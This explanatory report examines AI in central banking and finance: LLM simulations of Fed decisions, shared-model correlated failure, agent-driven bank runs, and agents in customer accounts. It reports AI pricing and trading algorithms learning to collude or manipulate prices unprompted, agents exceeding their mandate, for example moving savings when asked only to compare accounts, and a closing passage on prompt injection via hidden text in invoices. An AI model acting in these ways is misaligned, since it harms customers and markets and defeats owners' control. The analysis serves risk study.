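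Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this procedure for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. The average error was 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the simulated decision was within a quarter of a percentage point of the real one at 94.5% of meetings. But always predicting no change would have achieved this at 88% of meetings, because the Federal Reserve usually leaves its rate alone.

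The simulation did well on the 74 meetings at which the rate changed, which are a better test. Its average error was 12.8 basis points, compared with 37 for the forecast of no change, and it got the direction right 92% of the time. A similar simulation in *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) correctly predicted 93.75% of decisions in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 out of 16 meetings.

One worry is that GPT-4o's training data already covered most of these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it for the decisions without giving it any economic data, it answered correctly 97% of the time. They argue that the simulation did not depend on this recall, since the average error was 8.2 basis points before the model's training cutoff and 9.1 after it. Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings whose decisions the model had recalled correctly. This evidence is fairly convincing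 for ordinary meetings, but only 22 meetings fall after the cutoff, and none was an emergency.

Forecasts made in advance would be stronger evidence, and the early ones were poor. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions of a rate cut that month and a rise in June, but the Federal Reserve held its rate both times. A corrected version of the simulation gets both decisions right, but only in hindsight. Kazinnik and Sinclair planned to file a timestamped forecast before every meeting from July onward.

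The simulation's worst errors are the most relevant to a crisis. On 15 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a full percentage point at an emergency meeting, while the simulated committee cut by about a third of a point. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its rate by three quarters of a point at four meetings in a row, while the simulation raised it by only 0.23 to 0.38 points each time. (Kazinnik and Sinclair describe these as half-point rises, but the predicted rates they list imply smaller ones.) In October 2008 the simulation overshot, cutting by a full point when the Federal Reserve cut by half a point. It got the direction right at all of these meetings, but in an emergency the size of the move is a large part of the decision.

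Blockworks argued that the better a model can predict people, the more replaceable they become. By that standard, the committee is easiest to replace at routine meetings, where replacing it would matter least. The argument also has a gap, because predicting what the Federal Reserve will do is not the same as knowing what it should do, and a perfect imitation would repeat all its mistakes.

The simulation also didn't test how the agents would deal with the consequences of their own earlier decisions, because Kazinnik and Sinclair reset it to the real interest rate and the real state of the economy before each meeting. The agents decided only the rate and never had to choose which banks should receive emergency loans.

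The simulation is more informative about political pressure, which defenders of delegation hope software would resist. In one experiment, the president demanded a rate one percentage point lower. When the demand influenced only the simulated chair, the other agents outvoted the chair and the decision barely changed. When every agent heard the demand, the committee moved about 10 basis points toward it, although the message contained no economic information. A public demand for a higher rate had a similar effect in the other direction. Since Kazinnik and Sinclair built the agents to behave like human policymakers, a system designed for independence might resist pressure better.

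In another experiment, they gave the committee an imaginary economy with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, then replaced four of the twelve profiles. The committee's interest rate ended the year at 4.06% when the replacements were former officials who had favoured high rates, and at 2.38% when they were former officials who had favoured low rates. The economic data were identical, so an engineer who could edit the profiles of an automated committee could move its interest rate by more than one and a half percentage points.

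### An agent that manages a bank's cash

Another experiment tested AI on a much smaller job, managing one bank's cash during the day in a real-time gross settlement system, where banks settle large payments one by one and in full. Suppose a bank has £10 million available and £8 million of ordinary payments waiting, and it suspects that an urgent request to pay £5 million will arrive within the hour. If it pays everything now, it will have only £2 million left, too little to make the urgent payment on time. If it waits, its customers face a delay and other banks may run short.

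Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave this kind of problem to ChatGPT's reasoning model in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Their prompts described simulated situations, including sudden shortages of liquidity and payments with competing priorities. The model had no special training for the task, but its recommendations closely matched the practice of careful cash managers, who keep some liquidity in reserve while trying to limit delays.

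Aldasoro and Desai concluded that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management, and they discussed safeguards that central banks might need. They were more cautious in the journal version, where they described the scenarios as "stylized" and asked whether models could "assist" with the work. Assisting is closer to level 1 than to a system that sends the payments itself.

The result fits Danielsson and Uthemann's criteria, because routine cash management has plenty of data, stable rules and a fairly clear objective. But it is weak evidence of how an AI system would perform in a crisis, because the agent made recommendations in simplified situations with no real money at stake, and testing one agent leaves out how other banks would react to its choices. If several banks become nervous and hold back payments, they can together stop money from moving, even though each may be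 acting prudently.

### Human central bankers also fail

Defenders of delegation can object that all this compares AI with an ideal official. Real officials failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, and Friedman blamed the Federal Reserve for the Great Depression. Danielsson and Uthemann accept much of this. They point out that crises nearly always surprise the authorities, who would have prevented any they saw coming. They think AI's help would be most valuable in crises, because humans struggle so much with them.

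This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be perfect, but it justifies putting AI in charge only if AI would do better, and 2008 gives little reason to think it would. The danger had built up in structured credit, where banks packaged loans such as risky mortgages and divided the packages into slices. Nobody had an overview of that market. Danielsson and Uthemann add that some of the necessary data did not exist, and that the law prevented the authorities from combining much of the rest. A more capable model would have had the same information gaps, which is why they conclude that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors in preventing crises.

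AI might still help fill some of those gaps. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning, in which several authorities train a shared model on their own computers and exchange only the resulting numbers, not the confidential records. If something like this had existed before 2008, officials might have seen more of the risk, though people would still have made the decisions.

The reply also leaves out some differences in how humans and AI systems fail. If one supervisor misjudges a bank, a colleague may still judge the next bank correctly, whereas an authority that uses one model for every case will repeat the same error. People in a crisis can also invent new solutions. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of Sweden, which in 1992 developed a way to split a failing bank into a good bank with the sound assets and a bad bank with the rest. It is hard to say whether an AI system would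 have thought of this. Today's models are capable of new ideas, but somebody also had to persuade the government and the public to accept the plan.

In a direct comparison of responses to the March 2020 crisis, the human committee acted much more forcefully than Kazinnik and Sinclair's GPT-4o imitation of it. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is now an old model and was not asked to find the best policy. A fairer test would give a current model and a group of officials the same crises, all new to both, but there are too few real crises for that.

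### Lending without waiting for a person

Speed is the strongest argument for some automation in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks' own AI systems to shorten a run from days to minutes or hours, which may leave too little time for a committee to meet. They therefore want central banks to consider lending that starts without human approval once market indicators cross set thresholds. On the scale of delegation, this would be level 4, or level 3 if officials could stop it.

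Two critics of AI in crises can consistently recommend this because the task is much narrower than running a rescue. The facility would lend cash against collateral that the central bank had approved beforehand. It would also apply a haircut, lending less than the collateral is worth to protect the central bank if the collateral's price falls. A fixed program can do this. Danielsson and Uthemann also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI system would choose the intervention itself. That version would need an objective, which would bring back the difficulties of specifying one.

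Banks could still exploit the simple version. If they knew the threshold, some might hold less cash, or keep selling until the market reached it. Strict collateral rules and large haircuts would make this less profitable, but the central bank would have to set them before it knew what kind of crisis was coming. And lending only helps a bank that has good assets but is short of cash. If the bank's loans have gone bad, somebody still has to decide who bears the losses.

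## What happens when many AI systems move money at the same time?

A bank can test its own AI system thoroughly and still not know how it will behave alongside thousands of others. Many systems that depend on the same model could fail together. Even when every system does what its owner asked, they could also move money faster than people can respond, or learn to distort prices without anyone telling them to.

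### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks each face a 1% chance this year that the model behind their AI system fails badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen together is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

If ten banks use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of failing at all of them at once, then there is a 1% chance that all ten banks fail together. That chance would be far smaller if each bank used a separate model with the same 1% risk and the models failed independently. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examines the banks one at a time will see no difference.

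| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks with a failure | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank has a failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten do | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The shared model causes trouble less often, and a supplier with ten customers can probably afford more testing than any of them could alone. But the financial system copes with one bank's failure by relying on the others. If one bank's payment software stops, the other nine can lend to it and serve its customers, unless their software has stopped too. The failure of many systems at the same moment because they share a model, data or a supplier is called correlated failure.

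Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that 0.9 percentage points of each bank's 1% risk come from its own mistakes and 0.1 from a component that all ten share. The chance that they all fail together is then about 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times higher than if their failures were fully independent. Using different systems for most tasks gives little protection against a joint failure if every bank depends on the same critical component.

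The foundation model is an obvious candidate for that part, since three quarters of the firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models. Data is another. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, warn of a "risk monoculture", in which banks with different models still see risk the same way because they buy data from the same few vendors and collect the data that the same regulations require. Only the largest banks can afford to build their own models.

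Banks that share a model may still behave differently, because each adds its own instructions and limits. Gong argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how closely their actions are linked and how much infrastructure they share. That seems right, although he has not validated his conceptual framework against market data.

### The risk that remains however many banks there are

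Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the most detailed mathematical treatment of the problem. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but their monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They begin with one agent and adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance of a harmful action} \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius}$$

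An agent's blast radius is how much it can reach. If an agent has access to £2 million, has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action, and would lose half the money if it did, the expected harm is £1,000.

Nagaraj and Lee then consider a large group of agents built on one foundation model, and measure its risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In the example of ten banks with independent models, an average of about 1.4 models fail in the worst 1% of years. With a thousand independent models, only about 2% would fail in the worst 1% of years, because bad luck averages out. If the banks share one model, all of them fail in the worst 1% of years, whether there are ten or a thousand. They prove a general version of this result: the shared model sets a minimum level of risk that adding more agents cannot reduce.

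Agents that exchange instructions and results can also pass faults to one another. A fault spreads widely once the links between agents pass a critical threshold, which depends on how the group is divided and how varied its members are. Even without a shared fault, agents will start to act alike if each becomes more willing to copy the others under stress.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude in their monograph that monitoring, however good, cannot reduce the probability of eventually suffering irreversible harm, and that regulators therefore have to limit dependence on any single foundation model in advance. This follows from their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is reasonable for an instant payment that nobody can recall. But if a bank holds large payments for an hour before releasing them, a reviewer can intercept them, and the result no longer applies. Nagaraj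 and Lee don't establish how much of finance the result covers, which is an empirical question. All their numerical values are illustrative, and they describe fitting their model to real data as the central open problem.

### Running because others might run

AI systems without faults can still cause a crisis if each has good reason to act before the others do. Danielsson and Uthemann analyse this with a game in which many traders, some human and some AI, choose whether to stay invested or run, which means selling assets or withdrawing money. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run, $a$, reaches the financial system's resilience, $\theta$.

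| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | $0$ | $0$ |
| Stay | $-c$ | $b-c$ |

A trader who stays pays a cost $c$, such as the interest on borrowed money, and receives a larger amount $b$ only if the system survives. Each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of $\theta$ and runs if that estimate falls below a cutoff.

A trader whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share from zero to 100% as equally likely. The chance that fewer than $\theta$ run is then simply $\theta$, so staying is worth $b\theta - c$ on average. At the cutoff this must equal the zero from running, which gives the critical resilience

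$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}$$

With $c = 2$ and $b = 5$, the critical value is 0.4. A system with a resilience of 0.3 could survive if everyone stayed, since it fails only if at least 30% of traders run. It still collapses, because traders run for fear that others will.

AI may give traders in this game better estimates, which would not change $\theta^*$ but would make their behaviour more uniform. Fewer traders would leave a sound system by mistake, and nearly all traders would leave an unsound one. AI systems that rely on the same data also pay more attention to the same public signals. If those signals are precise enough compared with private information, the same facts can lead to either a calm market or a run, depending on what each trader expects the others to do.

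The third change is speed. Suppose that humans who try to run get out in time with probability $p$, while AI traders always do. If $\mu$ is the share of traders that are AI, the critical resilience becomes

$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\,[(1-\mu)p + \mu]$$

If $p$ is one half and $c/b$ is 0.4, a market with only human traders collapses when its resilience is below 0.2. If half the traders are AI, it collapses below 0.3. A market with resilience between 0.2 and 0.3 is therefore safe with slower, human traders but vulnerable when half are AI, even though its underlying condition is the same.

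However, the formula gives the same result for a human market in which everyone can get out in time. The extra fragility comes from removing delays, and a good banking app removes some of them too. Danielsson and Uthemann also assume that traders are rational and choose only once. They don't estimate $p$ or $\mu$ from data, so their model shows why faster exits can be dangerous but not how dangerous they are today.

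### A bank run in minutes

An example with a single bank shows the effect of timing. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and liquidity of 20. Customers who hold 40% of the deposits use AI agents that are all set to withdraw money on the same trigger, such as a certain fall in the bank's share price. When the share price falls that far, the agents ask for a total of 40 at the same time. The bank can pay only 20, so it has to find another 20 immediately.

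Now suppose the agents have different triggers, which go off over five days, so that they withdraw 8 a day. The table shows the bank's remaining liquidity if it raises no new cash, and if it raises 6 a day from the second day by borrowing or selling assets.

| End of day | One shared trigger | Spread out, no new cash | Spread out, 6 a day raised from day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short by 20 | 12 | 12 |
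| 2 | – | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | – | Short by 4 | 8 |
| 4 | – | – | 6 |
| 5 | – | – | 4 |

The agents withdraw the same 40 in every case. Spreading out the withdrawals doesn't save the bank by itself, but it gives the bank two days to find cash and time to correct a false rumour before the later triggers go off.

A sudden shortage of cash can make a bank insolvent. Say the bank also has 8 of its owners' money, so its loans are worth 88. If buyers pay only 80% of what the loans are worth, the bank must sell 25 of them to raise 20, and it loses 5. If they pay 70%, it must sell nearly 29 and loses about 8.6, which is more than its owners put in. The customers without agents, who hold the other 60, have not yet reacted, and they will have good reason to withdraw too when they hear what has happened.

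In this example, the bank keeps 20% of deposits in liquid form, so it can meet the agents' first demand only if they hold no more than that share. Anyone who discovers the agents' shared trigger can also try to set it off with a false story. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that even a small coordinated misinformation campaign could start a self-sustaining run.

People have already done something close to this without AI agents. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies in California, announced a large loss on its securities and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Regulators closed the bank that morning. The first day's withdrawals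 were about a quarter of all deposits, and the total over two days would have been more than four fifths. About 94% of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to leave. Phones and social media helped them withdraw their money quickly, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led that review, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could shorten the process further. Speaking at a conference on AI in finance in Milan, he said that agents could detect differences in interest rates or signs of instability and move deposits on their own, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes" (Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Banks and regulators might not have time to react. The danger is greater if many customers use similar agents, according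 to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), which also notes that Barr was speaking for himself and remains optimistic about AI in the long term.

Barr's scenario could happen without a panic. If a rival bank raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point, most savers leave their money where it is, but an AI agent told to find the best rate might move it that afternoon. This is good for savers, but banks make long-term loans because they expect most deposits to stay. If deposits left whenever a rival paid slightly more, a bank would have to hold more liquid assets or lend less.

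Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told US bank regulators in June 2026 that Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds if depositors had used AI agents. He told Banking Dive that he worried about agents with standing orders to withdraw everything at the first rumour of trouble. "Seconds" may be an exaggeration, since the payment system and the bank's own controls also take time. But the arrangement he describes, level 3 or 4 delegation by many depositors, is the one that would matter most.

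Others think such a run is unlikely soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, October 2026) reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stood in the way of an agent sweeping consumers' money out of their banks. Inertia does protect banks, because many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing. It would protect them less once customers delegated the decision to an agent, because customers would only have to overcome their inertia once, to set the agent up. Companies with large uninsured deposits, like most of Silicon Valley Bank's customers, have never been as passive as ordinary savers.

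A bank may be unable to verify whether a customer authorised an agent, and would presumably block agents it doubts. For now, this probably makes it less likely that agents will cause a bank run. However, banks and technology companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, and a good solution would also make fast withdrawals easier.

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 survey of financial contacts provides little evidence that financial firms expect AI agents to cause bank runs. Although 87% of the contacts named AI as a salient risk, the concerns that CNA listed were cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in the stock market if AI earnings disappoint.

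### Two accidents with simpler programs

Stock markets have used fast automatic trading for much longer. Two accidents there, neither involving a foundation model, show what can happen when programs act before people understand the situation.

The first was the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

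- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:41 to 2:45 p.m.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought many of the contracts and began selling them. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.
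- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m.** High-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** The exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover.
- **2:40 to 3:00 p.m.** In the wider market, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their recent values. Some shares sold for a penny. By 3:00 p.m. most prices had returned to normal.

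According to regulators, the fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program responded by selling faster. Each program's rule made some sense by itself, but together the programs drove the price down. US prosecutors later alleged another contributing cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large fake orders that contributed to the fall, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to manipulating the market with such orders.

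The second accident happened inside one company. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, began using new software to send customers' orders to the market. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed the new code on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a switch that had once turned this function on.

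From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The market opened at 9:30, and over the next 45 minutes Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, nearly all of it in those 45 minutes.

Staff made the problem worse while trying to stop it. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running the old function as well. The fault spread because staff, under pressure, applied the same wrong fix to all of them.

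In both cases people could read the programs' rules, and the damage still happened within an hour. Modern AI could do better in some ways. A model that could interpret the news might have detected that nothing in it justified a share price of one cent. But Danielsson and Uthemann point out that older trading programs usually have narrow goals in a single market, while AI systems can act across several markets and adapt to one another. They might also learn to anticipate trading halts, which have worked well against simpler programs.

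### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Competing firms normally keep prices low by trying to undercut each other. If they agree to stop, they form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Learning algorithms can reach a similar outcome without an agreement.

In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms repeatedly set prices (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Each firm used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, scores each by the profit that followed, and increasingly chooses those with high scores. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

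After many thousands of rounds, the programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. They earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and the two gradually returned to the high price. This is how a cartel punishes a member that cheats, and it suggests the programs had learned a strategy rather than simply failed to discover lower prices.

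Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied the question in financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders were learning algorithms with private information about the value of an asset. A trader with such information profits most by keeping its orders small, since large orders move the price and reveal what the trader knows. But if several traders have the same information, each can gain by trading more aggressively before the others do. The algorithms often held back instead, and together made more profit than they would have by competing.

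They did so in two ways. In some markets, the algorithms learned to punish aggressive trading, much as Calvano's programs punished price cuts. In noisier markets, the cause was a flaw in how they learned. An algorithm that lost money after an aggressive trade would abandon that strategy for good, even if it was sound. Because all the algorithms learned the same way, they all made this mistake, and the outcome resembled a cartel. This is another correlated failure, but here the traders profit at other investors' expense.

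These experiments used simple algorithms that needed a long time to learn in a stable environment, and real markets are seldom that stable. Collusion also weakened as Calvano and colleagues added firms. With four firms, the programs earned a little over half of the extra profit available from collusion. The risk may therefore be fairly low for a stock with hundreds of active traders and higher for a specialised bond that four banks trade.

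Language models seem to need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave pricing decisions to agents built on GPT-4 and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions greatly changed how high the prices went, even though the instructions never mentioned collusion. A firm could therefore encourage collusion by accident, and a regulator who read its instructions might find nothing wrong.

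Evidence from real markets is scarcer. The best comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the experiments, although the researchers had to infer from pricing changes which stations used the software.

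Barr raised the same concern in Milan, citing research suggesting that self-learning algorithms can collude or manipulate prices without being told to. Unlike collusion, manipulation takes only one system, which can place orders and cancel them before they are filled so that others misjudge demand. If a system learns only from its profits, nothing discourages it from doing this unless its developers add a safeguard.

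### Could AI make markets calmer?

One argument for AI traders is that human traders panic and copy each other. A system that compares a share's price with the company's prospects might keep buying when frightened people are selling, and so stop a fall early.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept part of this argument. In their game, better information prevents unnecessary exits from a sound system. They expect AI to absorb small shocks and reduce everyday price movements, but to make extreme events worse. The ten banks face the same trade-off because sharing a model gives them fewer incidents overall but a larger one when the model fails. A society could reasonably accept that trade-off if the extreme events were rare and manageable enough.

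The most direct evidence on herding comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee. Lee also co-wrote the 2026 monograph on shared models. The paper repeats a classic laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding means ignoring the hint and following the others.

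The language models herded less than people had, relying mainly on their private hints. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But when the instructions explicitly told the models to maximise profit, as a trading firm's almost certainly would, they herded in situations where herding was profitable.

The experiment also gives each participant a separate hint, so independent thinkers will often make different trades. A real market might lack that diversity. If a thousand copies of one model read the same news report, they could all decide to sell without copying one another, so a lower tendency to copy others would not prevent the problem. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr worried about this situation, in which a few models with overlapping training data respond to new information in similar ways.

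A better test would give many copies of several commercial models the same news and the same portfolio, then compare the spread of their trades with that of human professionals. It would also need to include the limits and instructions that firms use in practice, since these could make the trades more varied or more alike. Real trading data cannot yet settle the question because, as far as Barr knows, generative AI is not widely used for autonomous trading.

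## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

AI agents could cause a bank run even if every one of them did exactly what its owner asked. A more basic worry for owners is that an agent may do something they never asked for. People often treat three separate problems here as one, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Problem | In a bank | In an election office |
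|---|---|---|
| The agent has no valid permission | A thief's agent logs in with a stolen password and sends a payment | A former contractor's agent opens the voter roll through an account that nobody closed |
| The agent exceeds its permission | A customer asks an agent to compare savings accounts, and it moves the money | A clerk asks an agent to list possible duplicates on the roll, and it deletes them |
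| An attacker turns the agent against its owner | Hidden text in an invoice instructs the agent to pay a criminal | Hidden text in an emailed form instructs the agent to change voters' addresses |

Stricter identity checks might stop the thief's agent, but not the agent that moved the savings, because it had a real customer's permission to log in. They also would not stop the agent that paid the criminal, because it had permission to make payments and was following a false instruction.

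### Agents in customers' accounts

Madison Mills reported on the news site Axios (*Scoop*, 22 October 2026) that major US banks had found unapproved AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said that customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords. Most banks' rules forbid this and require people to log in themselves. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

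Evidence for those other cases is thin. Mills gave one example in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. She said the agents were largely doing what their users wanted, and were not hacking or emptying accounts. Reuters separately confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that some agents had gone beyond their instructions came only from Axios, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* pointed out. Nobody has confirmed that a customer lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The transfers and purchases that alarmed bank executives were ones they feared agents might make next.

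Banks also have trouble telling an agent that a user has authorised from one that has got into the account by itself, one executive told Madison Mills. Some agents that seemed to act independently may therefore have been following instructions. A customer who tells an agent to "sort out this overdraft fee" has arguably asked it to call the bank, but the bank never sees that instruction.

Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although it had begun to block outside agents. The block may be a precaution, or it may be a response to agents that customers have invited in, which are not rogue in the usual sense.

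The only figure for the scale of the problem comes from Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, IBTimes UK reported. This is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, but it excludes any agents that Schwab failed to recognise.

On 13 October, before the Axios report, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not admit just any outside agent because doing so was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson for Chase, its consumer bank, later told CBS News that customers should not give anyone their passwords, but that the bank supports data sharing through approved providers.

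Other large banks also let outside agents view accounts but not move money by themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Citigroup refuses to let agents log in as the customer but offers read-only access through approved connections, and Schwab is building something similar. Morgan Stanley has gone further with companies. It is opening the platforms it uses to administer employee share plans to its corporate clients' own agents, and it expects to offer this to all 3,400 of those clients by next year, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*.

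David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied that the reports had confused helpful software with hackers. Most of the agents had their users' permission, he said, so their actions were "in no way cyberattacks". That is a fair reading of what Axios found. Sacks wanted banks to support such agents, but he also called full access with a customer's password a different category of risk. For banks that wanted limits, he suggested read-only access, which is close to what the banks were already offering.

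Some politicians went well beyond the evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that agents acting in accounts without authorisation was "what's happening right now" and called for a pause in AI development, according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says*. Senator Mark Warner used the episode to promote his bill on AI agents.

### Why a valid login does not prove consent

Before a bank releases a payment that an AI agent has requested, it would ideally know who is operating the account, whether the customer appointed that agent, and whether the customer agreed to this payment. A correct password is weak evidence on the first point and almost none on the other two, because it proves only that whoever typed it knows it.

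Suppose a customer gives an agent her password and asks it to find cheaper electricity. The agent signs a contract with a new supplier and pays a £200 deposit. The bank's records contain a valid login, a legitimate company and a sufficient balance, and they look the same whether the customer wanted a list of offers or a switch to a new supplier. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) covered a panel at a November 2026 banking conference that discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software, since a bank may see only what the agent spent.

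A spending limit solves part of the problem. A £50 cap would have stopped the agent from paying the deposit, but a cap does not prevent bad decisions within it. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend is not the same as authorising it to judge. An agent with £500 for a flight can stay within budget and still buy a ticket for the wrong week.

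Keeping an agent within its authority is harder when it relies on other services. It may use one company's model, a second company's price data and a third company's payment service, and it may hire another agent for part of the job. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that somebody must then be able to check not only that the account holder authorised the agent, but also that each economically important step stayed within the owner's mandate. He wants agents to leave records from which an auditor can reconstruct their actions. He sees such limits as a way to let people safely delegate more tasks to agents.

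ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners, avoids most of these problems by asking the customer to confirm every purchase. An agent can find a pair of running shoes and prepare the purchase, but the user has to approve it with a security check such as a fingerprint. The system creates a substitute card number for the payment only after that approval, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. This arrangement is level 2 on the scale of delegation.

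According to ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), OpenAI has indicated that users may later be able to approve a set of purchases in advance, within limits on amount, product type or period. That would be more convenient and would move the product towards level 3, but it would also bring back the question of what happens when an agent misreads its mandate. The current version asks for approval so often that users may start approving purchases without checking them, a form of automation bias.

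### Who bears the loss?

US law protects bank customers better against thieves than against people they trusted. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, a customer who promptly reports a stolen card or password normally loses no more than $50. But customers who let a friend use their card are generally liable for everything the friend spends, even beyond what they agreed, until they tell the bank that the friend may no longer use it. If an AI agent is treated like the friend, a customer who shared a password with it could bear the whole loss from payments they never agreed to. It is unclear whether software, or the company that runs it, counts as a person under this rule.

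FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some banks already say customers are responsible if they give AI agents access to their accounts. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position when a senator asked who should pay for an unauthorised transfer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told a House committee in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build.

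The customer writes the instruction but can't inspect the model. The developer can test the agent but may not know a particular bank's rules. The bank can stop the payment but often doesn't know what the customer asked for. A sensible law would probably divide losses among the three according to who could have prevented them, which would require a reliable record of the customer's instruction.

A low error rate could still lead to many disputes. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one payment out of 1,000. A customer whose agent makes 20 payments a month would see a mistake about once every four years and might reasonably consider the agent reliable. A bank with a million such customers would face 20,000 mistaken payments a month. If those payments averaged £50, somebody would have to absorb £1 million every month.

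Developer liability also works less well when many losses happen at once. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an AI company could compensate a single victim but would go bankrupt if its agents liquidated hundreds of billions of dollars across millions of accounts. RedState quoted this warning but noted that nobody had established that agents were draining accounts. His scenario is extreme, but the reasoning is sound. This is another case of correlated failure, and an insurer that covered many users of one model would face it too.

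### When an attacker gives the instructions

A customer's agent has to read things that other people wrote, such as emails, invoices and websites. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the customer. Conventional banking software is less exposed because it keeps commands separate from data, whereas a language model receives both as text and has to work out which is which.

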